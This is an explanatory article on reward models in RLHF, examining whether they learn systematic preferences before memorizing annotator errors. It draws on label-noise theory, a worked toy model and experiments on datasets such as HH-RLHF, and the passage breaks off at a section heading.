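# Do reward models learn systematic preferences before memorizing annotator errors?

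## What is a reward model trained on, and what counts as an annotator error?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers of AI assistants use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. Many of the human comparisons are wrong or inconsistent, and a network can fit comparisons in two ways. It can learn a shared preference pattern, which holds across many comparisons and carries over to new ones, or it can memorize a comparison, fitting it in a way that depends on having seen that same comparison in training. Neural networks trained on partly wrong labels often learn many of the shared patterns before they memorize much. If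 reward models behave the same way, developers could stop training before the model fits the errors, or use the order of learning to find them, though whether this works depends on what the errors are like.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response that someone preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the pairs in its widely used dataset HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. For a separate set, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. They also rated how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest rating and gave the remaining 162,000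 or so equal weight. It selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's.

OpenAI got more pairs from each prompt by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Nine responses yield 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch (one pass over the data), because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

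Training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that either one is preferred is 50%. If one leads by 2 points, its probability is 88%. For a labeled pair, the margin m is the score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the other. The loss on that pair is −log σ(m), and each training step pushes m upward in proportion to 1 − σ(m).

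Suppose A is better than B and the model already scores it 2 points higher. If the annotator correctly chose A, the margin is 2, the loss is 0.13 and the push is 0.12. If the annotator wrongly chose B, the margin is −2, the loss is 2.13 and the push is 0.88 in the opposite direction, about seven times as strong. At the start of training, all margins are near zero and every label pushes with about the same force, 0.5, so the model moves in the direction most labels favor. As the model improves, the push from correct labels shrinks and the push from wrong labels grows.

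### When is a label wrong?

If seven in ten people prefer A to B, and the one person who labeled the pair chose B, that label may be a mistake or an honest minority view.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not determine whether a label favoring the lower-utility response is an annotator error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to both utilities and picks the response with the higher sum, and that the bias differences follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, an annotator who picks the lower-utility response has an unusual bias and reports it faithfully. But the paper notes that the same formula also follows from fixed scores and random choices, in which case the label is a random error. One label per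 pair is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

If ten pairs look alike to the model, and seven are labeled A and three B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts A with 70% probability, which is the right answer about the population. At that point, each A pair contributes a gradient of 0.3 toward A and each B pair contributes 0.7 toward B, so the two totals cancel at 2.1. The model can lower the loss further only by telling the three B pairs apart from the other seven. On a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of its label approaches 100%. Fitting a pair this way is memorization, and it is harmful even when the label reflects the annotator's real preference.

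On average, trained reward models stay roughly near the 70%. Anthropic typically trained for one epoch, and its helpfulness models were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons. When they predicted 70%, people agreed about 70% of the time. But in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that standard reward models gave much the same score gaps to pairs that split the annotators as to pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every individual label. The two results are compatible because a model can be right on average at each level of confidence without identifying which pairs are divisive.

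Surprising labels come from at least four places, and it matters a good deal which.

Some annotator errors are slips: the annotator misread, clicked the wrong side or had no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. People seldom catch such slips afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants choose between AI responses, then secretly showed them the rejected response as their choice. They did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and many justified the choice they had not made. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their choices would not reveal most slips, but it does not show how often slips happen.

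Other labels are close calls. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user wants help with a running routine; one reply asks what kind of running, and the other asks what kind of program. An annotator could reasonably prefer either reply and might choose differently a week later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 judgments after three days. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time overall, 58.6% for the 29 preferences they had first called slight and 73.9% for the 46 they had called strong. Strong preferences would be expected to repeat more often, but with so few judgments the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps more striking, about a quarter of the strong preferences did not repeat.

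Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues classed 39% of pairs in the dataset MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 as diverging, excluding disagreements that involved only ties and slight preferences. In the samples they examined by hand, the length or level of detail of the responses played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, and underspecified prompts in about a fifth. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. In most of these disagreements no annotator is mistaken, but mixing their labels still causes problems. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on spurious cues such as text format.

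Finally, many annotators can share a bias. The best-known case is a preference for longer responses. Anthropic's crowdworkers also often preferred replies containing broken web links, because few of them checked the links. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even inconsistent annotators can share a bias. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale.

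*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn as structure, from random variation, which it cannot. A slip is a random error. Nothing in the pair predicts it, so a model can fit it only by memorizing. The broken links are a shared error, and a reward model can learn to score links higher just as it learns to score correct answers higher. Taste falls in between. One person's preference for bullet points is consistent, but if the dataset does not record who labeled each pair, the training data has conflicting labels on similar pairs.

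### Three ways to simulate errors

Researchers rarely know which real labels are wrong, so they usually add errors themselves. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives a common notation for these errors, developed for robot-control tasks. Let N be the probability that the label on a given pair is flipped. If an accurate annotator would choose A with probability P, the noisy one chooses A with probability (1 − N)·P + N·(1 − P).

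The simplest choice is a constant N, known as uniform flips. The experiments in *PLC-DPO* (2026) swap the two responses in each training pair independently, at rates from 0 to 30%. If the annotator is otherwise perfect and 20% of labels are flipped, the best prediction for every pair is an 80% chance that the label favors the better response, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.4. The flips bring scores closer together but don't change the ranking, as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

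A more lifelike choice makes errors likelier when the two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues set

P(correct label) = σ(β × quality gap)

where β stands for the annotator's skill. At β = 0 the labels are coin tosses, and as β grows they approach perfection. If both responses come from one language model whose response quality follows a normal distribution, and β times the standard deviation equals 1, then 67.5% of labels are correct. Doubling either the skill or the spread raises this to 77.8%. The formula has the same shape as Bradley-Terry, so a model that fits such labels perfectly recovers the true quality gaps multiplied by β, and again the ranking survives.

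True quality gaps are unknown, so experimenters substitute the score gaps of an already trained reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) did this on HH-RLHF, with flip probabilities scaled to average 20% and 40%. Li and colleagues and Wu used a cruder version that flips every pair whose gap falls below a cutoff. The sigmoid flips a close pair at most half the time, whereas the cutoff always flips it, which is a rule a model could learn. Results from the cutoff version are therefore evidence about shared errors as well as close calls.

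Finally, N can depend on a feature of the pair. Li and colleagues made label flips depend on how much torque a simulated robot's joints applied; for text, the feature might be length or formatting. If N exceeds one half wherever the feature is present, most labels on those pairs are wrong, and the reward model minimizes its loss by scoring the worse response higher, even with more data of the same kind.

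### How often are real labels wrong?

The usual starting point is how often annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that labelers in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, and Wu's participants matched the HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement also depends on the question asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, but on 61.65% when they had to give a single overall preference. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement was close to 80% on 300 samples, the highest of these human figures, while language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

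None of these agreement rates can be converted into an error rate. If two annotators each err independently on 16% of pairs, they agree about 73% of the time, close to OpenAI's figure. They also agree about 73% of the time if nobody errs but opinion on every pair is split 84 to 16. A shared bias hides errors further by raising agreement, because two people who are both fooled by a broken link agree with each other. This may also have raised the 90% agreement among language models, which may well share biases.

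Measuring annotator error directly requires a known right answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward defined by the task in two simulated robot-hand datasets, and found that 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted it. Random mistakes alone should not push the rate above 50%, so the annotators were probably judging the clips by something other than that reward. This leaves it unclear which of their labels should count as errors.

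Text has no such answer key, so researchers use a model to estimate which labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five common datasets. Cleanlab is a software library that flags examples whose labels conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
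|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The range is very wide, and the method may explain much of it. Pan and colleagues model single responses labeled high or low, rather than pairs. Their HH-RLHF sample count is about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset, so each comparison was probably entered as one "good" and one "bad" response. A decent reply that lost to a better one would then be labeled "bad", and Cleanlab could flag it even though the comparison was correct. They don't report having people check the flagged items.

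The low figures are no more trustworthy. The 1.44% rate for PKU-SafeRLHF is surprisingly low given the one-third disagreement in *Safe RLHF*, a related project, though rating the severity of a single response may be easier than comparing two. Wu points to a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. A classifier trained on consistently wrong labels learns to predict them, so it is unlikely to flag them as errors.

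Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give a second estimate of label noise in HH-RLHF, based on individual pairs, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the models' margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models together still ranked those pairs against their labels after training on them. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. So the margin is related to label quality, at least as judged by GPT-4. But the 25% also depends on how long the ten models trained. If they had trained until they memorized every label, all the margins would be positive and the estimated noise would be zero.

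## Why would a network learn shared patterns before individual wrong labels?

Each training step adds up the gradients from many preference pairs. When those gradients would move a weight in the same direction, they accumulate and the weight changes quickly. The gradient from a random labeling error is outweighed by the majority on every weight it shares with other pairs, so the network can fit the error only through features peculiar to that one pair. A toy model small enough to solve by hand shows how much sooner the network learns the shared pattern.

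### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has one weight u that all pairs share and one private weight v_i for each pair i. The shared weight might reflect how much the model values a correct answer. The private weight stands for anything that makes pair i recognizable, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. For a correctly labeled pair, the margin is

m = a·u + b·v_i

where a and b determine how strongly each weight affects the score. For a flipped pair, the shared pattern counts against the label, so a·u gets a minus sign, while raising v_i still favors the recorded label.

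Let a = b = 1, and take 10,000 pairs with 25% of the labels flipped at random. All weights start at zero, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the pairs. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One unit of time corresponds to 100 steps over the full dataset at a learning rate of 0.01.

At the start, when every label pushes with a force of 0.5, three quarters of the pairs push the shared weight up and one quarter push it down:

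du/dt = 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25

Only one pair pushes on each private weight, and because the loss is an average over 10,000 pairs, that push counts for one ten-thousandth:

dv_i/dt = 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00005

The shared weight therefore starts out 5,000 times as fast. It grows until the pushes from correct and flipped pairs balance:

0.75 × (1 − σ(u)) = 0.25 × σ(u)

This gives σ(u) = 0.75, so u levels off near ln 3, or about 1.1. It gets 90% of the way there in about 11 time units and 99% in about 23. By then the private weights have barely moved. The model gives each flipped label a probability of 25%, so it ranks all 10,000 pairs correctly, including the 2,500 whose labels are wrong.

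Fitting the flips takes much longer. A flipped pair now has a margin of −ln 3 and pushes on its private weight with a force of 0.75, still divided by 10,000. If u stays where it is, the margin rises at a rate of (1 − σ(m))/n, which equals 1/(n(1 + e^m)). The time it takes to reach zero, the point where the model starts to favor the wrong response, is

t = n × ∫ (1 + e^m) dm, from −ln 3 to 0, = n × (ln 3 + 2/3) ≈ 17,700

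That is over 700 times as long as the shared weight took to settle. Holding u fixed is a harmless simplification. If u can move, it drifts up to about 1.2 while the private weights grow, and the time rises to about 19,500.

### What the example leaves out

The head start depends on the coefficients a and b. A larger coefficient increases both the gradient on a weight and the weight's effect on the margin, so that part of the margin initially grows at a rate proportional to the coefficient's square. With a = 1, b would have to be about 71 for the private part of the margin to start growing as fast as the shared part. In a real network these coefficients change during training, because the network learns the features as well as the weights on them.

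In the example, the speed at which a weight changes depends on how many pairs push it in the same direction, whether or not their labels are right. A weight shared by k pairs whose labels agree initially changes k times as fast as a weight used by only one pair. A correct preference that appears in only a few pairs is therefore slow to learn, and wrong labels that follow a rule are learned faster than isolated errors because they share a weight.

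Real networks also have no weights reserved for single pairs. Every pair's text overlaps with the text of other pairs, so fitting one flipped label also changes the scores of similar pairs.

The shared weight's lead also depends on the optimizer. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If Adam processed all 10,000 pairs at every step, the private weights would at first change as fast as the shared one, and the flipped pairs' margins would start out staying near zero instead of falling toward −ln 3. With small batches, a private weight gets a gradient only once per epoch, so the shared weight again learns faster, though by less than under plain gradient descent. Adam's effect should be milder in a real network, where private information is spread over many weights, but the figure of 5,000 clearly doesn't predict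 how large the lead would be there.

### Image classifiers and two theorems

The idea comes from image classification. Researchers had found that deep networks can fit random labels, which raised the possibility that they also memorize real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real and random data. In one experiment, they trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starts. On real data, the network classified some images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network simply memorized each example, all examples should be about equally hard to learn, so the real images must have patterns that some of them fit better than others.

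The more direct evidence came from experiments that replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) with random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted all its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. Over the same period, the network's decision boundaries became more intricate. For a growing share of images, a change too small for a person to notice could change the predicted class.

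Arpit and colleagues also measured how many epochs a network needed to fit its training set perfectly. Larger datasets took longer, and the increase was much steeper when noise had replaced some of the images. In the toy model, by contrast, the number of epochs needed to fit a flip does not depend on the size of the dataset if the model trains on one pair at a time at a fixed learning rate. This is probably because the toy model gains a private weight with every new pair, whereas a network of fixed size has to fit more exceptions with the same weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

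*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proves that the same order can occur in a linear model. The data are two high-dimensional Gaussian clusters centered at v and −v. With probability Δ, a coin toss replaces a point's label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The classifier learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is also the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear reward model if each point is the difference between two responses' features.

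The proof has three parts:

- **Early learning.** Until a certain time T, each step has a substantial component in the direction of v, which separates the true clusters. Accuracy on the mislabeled points, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50% to above 99.99%.
- **A change in the balance.** Over the same period, correctly labeled points push less and mislabeled points push more.
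- **Memorization.** If training continues forever, the classifier fits every wrong label.

Here the direction v corresponds to the shared weight, and the noise in each point to the private weights, because in a space with enough dimensions every point has a component that the others barely share.

The theorem applies only when the noise around the centers is small and the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of points. With 20% of labels wrong, the number of dimensions must be between 80% and 100% of the number of points. A linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, with 4,000 features and 160,000 pairs, would be far outside this range and could not memorize random flips at all. An ordinary reward model can memorize them because training also changes the features. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long memorization takes, so it can't be used to work out how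 long the window for stopping is.

Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence in a ResNet-34, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, then later switched to the wrong labels. To prevent this, they recorded the network's earlier predictions and added a term to the loss that keeps later predictions close to them. The term counteracts the growing influence of wrong labels on training and stops the influence of correct labels from fading.

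Slightly earlier, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a theorem about early stopping in a nonlinear network, in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent minimizes squared error. The true labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. At most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster may be wrong, which allows 25% wrong labels for two classes labeled −1 and 1 but less than 3% for ten evenly spaced classes. If the network is wide enough, after a limited number of steps it predicts the true label for every training input, including the mislabeled ones.

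The proof uses a matrix of how much each prediction would change with a small change in each weight. For clustered data, this matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones. Gradient descent makes fast progress along the directions with large singular values, in which many predictions move together. The true labels lie mostly along these directions, while random errors lie mostly along the slower ones. The toy model is an extreme case, with one singular value of about 100, for the shared weight, and 9,999 equal to 1. Li and colleagues found that only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest in a network trained to tell airplanes from automobiles on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

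A second result is that a network's weights must move far from where they started to give two nearly identical inputs different labels, because the network has to amplify a tiny difference into a large one. The closer the inputs, the farther the weights must move. Stopping training early keeps the weights from moving that far.

The assumption that similar inputs have the same true label is doubtful for preferences. Two solutions to a math problem can differ in a single digit, and that digit can decide which one is better. A network would have to move its weights far from their initial values to learn this correct distinction, just as it would to fit a randomly flipped label.

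Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, ran a cleaner test of whether a fitted label flip carries over to new examples. They measured how closely a network's predictions followed the wrong labels among MNIST images of the same true digit. This association grew on training images as the network memorized, but stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels, as it should if random flips contain nothing to generalize. In another run, they gave every training image a random wrong label. Accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks had learned to avoid the right answer, which is a shared pattern even though every training label was wrong.

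### What pretraining changes

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which already has features for telling a polite reply from a rude one or a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. In the toy model, this corresponds to a larger a. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied how pretraining affects the order of learning. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news text, after randomly permuting up to half of the training labels.

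BERT went through three phases when trained on data with some wrong labels. During fitting, performance on training and validation data rose quickly. During settling, both stayed nearly flat for several epochs, and BERT fitted almost none of the wrong labels. During memorization, training performance rose again as BERT fitted the wrong labels, and validation performance fell. When 30% of the labels were wrong, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases.

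Pretraining seems to account for most of this. A BERT trained from random weights performed worse, had no settling phase, and fitted the wrong labels steadily throughout training. But pretraining is not sufficient, because an image network pretrained on a large photo collection went straight from fitting to memorization on CIFAR-10.

Tänzer and colleagues also found that settling lasted longer when there was less noise. The toy model behaves the same way. Fitting a flipped pair takes about 30,900 time units with 10% of labels flipped and about 7,400 with 40% flipped, because with fewer flips the shared weight settles at a higher value and each flipped pair starts from a lower margin. If this carries over to reward models, there is least time to stop training before the model fits wrong labels on the noisiest datasets, where stopping matters most.

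The gap between the phases was wide enough for the team to find the wrong labels. After four epochs, they split the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group and treated the high-loss group as mislabeled. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are wrong with the share of wrong examples that it flags, was 94.0% at 10% noise and 97.9% at 50%. Wrong labels should be harder to find in preference data, because a close call between two responses has a fairly high loss even when the label is right. A word in a news story usually has one clear label, so a high loss is a strong sign of an error.

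The same study shows that a network that favors common patterns can miss rare ones that are correct. When the team removed most of the sentences containing one type of name, BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted that type at all and about 100 before its performance leveled off. On biomedical text, it needed almost 50 to begin predicting the type. With only ten examples, BERT treated a correctly labeled type of name much like noise. One of the examples it most often learned and then forgot was the word "The", labeled as part of a place name, in a sentence about a cricket match between England and Pakistan. The researchers considered the label an error, but the place was presumably The Oval, a cricket ground in London, which would mean BERT was forgetting a correct label.

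### Larger language models

It is less clear how long larger models ignore wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, a task with two possible labels, like a preference pair. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives these accuracies on clean test reviews:

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
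|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Flipping 20% of labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 9 to 37. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. With 40% flipped, most labels are still right, so a model that had learned only the shared pattern should have lost little accuracy. The large drops suggest that fitting the flipped labels damaged predictions on new reviews, although a smaller majority also makes the pattern harder to learn. The accuracies are all from the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint may have done better.

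Label noise can damage a model within one epoch. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on science questions that the models could already answer with over 80% accuracy. When a small amount of label noise was added, performance collapsed under the standard log-likelihood loss but stayed stable under a loss that maximizes the label's probability instead of its logarithm.

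Gradient size helps explain the difference between the two losses. If the model gives a label probability p, the gradient with respect to the logit has size 1 − p under the standard loss and p(1 − p) under the alternative. For a wrong label that the model considers 1% likely, these sizes are 0.99 and about 0.01. The Bradley-Terry loss is also logarithmic, so it too produces large gradients for such labels. Pretraining makes the shared pattern easy to learn, but it can also make the model confident early, and each wrong label then does more damage.

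Greater model size probably shortens the window too. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested how often language models could reproduce training documents word for word. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of 200 documents after up to six epochs, while 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% after one epoch. A 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion ones, possibly because the researchers had not tuned its training settings separately. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and also found that the larger ones were more prone to over-memorization as training went on. Neither study used wrong labels. But a preference label is a single bit, which should be easier to memorize than a document, so training for one epoch may protect a very large reward model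 less well than a small one.

### When the shared pattern is hard to find

Two studies of arithmetic found opposite orders of learning. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the 40,000 training examples. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit on nearly all the mislabeled examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

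The model kept computing the right answers even after memorizing the wrong ones. When Du and colleagues decoded the predictions of its intermediate layers on mislabeled examples, the second layer predicted the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10%. By the next layer, these figures were close to 0% and 100%. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Erasing the information about who the mentor is made it worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, even though a model could in principle recall them without it. Memorization had built on the general method instead of replacing it, which may be why accuracy on new problems stayed near perfect. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) also found that language models kept improving on new logic puzzles while they memorized the training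 puzzles.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that training accuracy rose slightly earlier on wrong labels than on correct ones, and that the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Their two-layer networks learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113, from data that included randomly chosen wrong answers. The networks became good at new sums only long after they had fitted the whole training set.

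The tasks differ in how easy the rule is to find. In four-digit addition, the first digit of the answer depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, and thousands of examples share each combination. In the modular task, the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56. At first the correct answers look nearly as arbitrary as the wrong ones, and the network has to memorize both. Early changes in the loss fit this explanation. In the toy reward model, the first steps increase the loss on flipped pairs because the correctly labeled majority moves the model's predictions away from the flipped labels. Liu and Lu found that the first steps reduced the loss on both correct and wrong labels, which suggests that the gradients from the correct examples had little in common.

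They also report the reversed order on MNIST, but those figures do not show memorization. After one step, their network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that misclassifies 97.1% of images would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. After the second step, their network matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones.

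The modular result also depends on processing the whole dataset at every step. Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches, because a step that helps memorize the wrong labels in one batch seldom helps with those in the next. Their networks eventually learned the rule even when they fitted the wrong labels. With 80% of labels wrong, keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights raised accuracy on new sums to nearly 100%.

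Pretrained models can also memorize first. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) followed language models as they trained on grade-school math problems. Some models reached correct answers in varied ways before they could reproduce the training solutions word for word. Others had low accuracy until they began to copy those solutions, and the study suggests that they were mostly learning to map each question to its stored solution. A reward model's order of learning may therefore differ between preferences in the same dataset. Preferring a polite reply to a rude one takes little more than a feature the pretrained model already has. But if the model can't tell a valid proof from one with a subtle gap, it may memorize those labels one by one, whether right or wrong.

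## Does a reward model still learn the right preferences when labels are flipped at random?

In the toy model, short training on randomly flipped labels does not change how responses are ranked, as long as most labels are right. A real reward model trained briefly on such labels should therefore rank clean pairs almost as well as one trained on the original data. Most experiments find this. The result is weaker evidence that reward models learn preferences before errors than it seems, because random errors also cancel out when a model learns from many pairs at once.

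### One epoch on HH-RLHF

Wu, whose annotators mostly failed to notice when their choices had been swapped, also ran the most detailed test of what swapped labels do to a reward model. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Two models trained on each version for one epoch: DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, from five random seeds, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, from three. All of them faced the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu left alone. DeBERTa's results were:

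| Labels swapped | Drop in test accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

With half the labels swapped, accuracy was at chance, so the clean model must have ranked about 67% of test pairs correctly. Swapping 30% of the labels reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about a quarter. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, so swapping 30% at random leaves about 35% wrong.

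The test labels contain errors too, which hides some of the damage. If 15% of them are wrong at random, a real 10-point drop in accuracy shows up as 7 points. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 68% to 66% with 20% of labels flipped and to 60% with 40%. A model trained on the curated Skywork-Reward data lost much more. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs from outside its training set, fell from 84% to 69% with 20% flipped and to 61% with 40%.

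Wu's swaps also changed more rankings than one would expect from the accuracy figures. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Most of these were presumably near-ties. With 30% swapped, 20.4% of rankings changed. Some of these changes would have happened without the swaps, because two models trained on identical labels from different seeds also disagree on close pairs.

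### Why the margin halves while accuracy holds

The average margin on test pairs fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that DeBERTa's average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Wu treats this as losing half the reward signal, which the usual accuracy check does not detect.

But correct learning should also shrink the margin. Suppose the original labels favor one response in a pair 90% of the time. A calibrated model gives that pair a margin of 2.2. After 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, they favor the same response only 77% of the time, and the correct margin falls to 1.2, a little over half the original. The clearer the original preference, the lower the swap rate needed to halve the margin. Even for near-ties, a 25% swap rate is enough, because their margins shrink in proportion to 1 − 2 × the swap rate.

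DeBERTa's 16.3% is therefore about what to expect from a model that learned the swapped labels' true odds. Gemma's 32.6% is too high for that. Either some of the Gemma models were poorly calibrated or the curve is inaccurate, which is possible because Wu tested no swap rate between 30% and 50%.

Wu's breakdown by confidence is better evidence against memorization. With clean labels, 39.0% of test predictions were both correct and highly confident. With half the labels swapped, almost none were, but highly confident errors did not become more common. One would expect more of these errors if fitting individual swapped pairs had affected predictions on new pairs.

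The lost accuracy matters when developers use a reward model to pick responses. Wu had each model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. Picking with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, picking with a model trained on 50% swaps raised it by about zero, and the other models fell in between. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not have changed the picks, because they depend only on the order of the responses. The clean model has an unfair advantage in this test because it grades its own picks.

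The scores also depended more on length as the noise increased. Wu summarizes this as a rise in correlation from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and the 0.39 is a rank correlation at 50% swaps. The ordinary correlation rose clearly, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps, then fell to 0.15 at 50% because the scores were squeezed toward zero.

Random swaps weaken the link between length and preference as much as any other link. The model probably still learned to rank by length because length is a pattern easy enough to learn from one epoch of noisy labels, while subtler preferences need more consistent evidence. This does not explain the result at 50% swaps, where the labels contain no information about length or anything else. In that case, the ranking by length probably came from the pretrained model and the random weights of the new scoring layer.

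### Swapping chosen pairs instead of random ones

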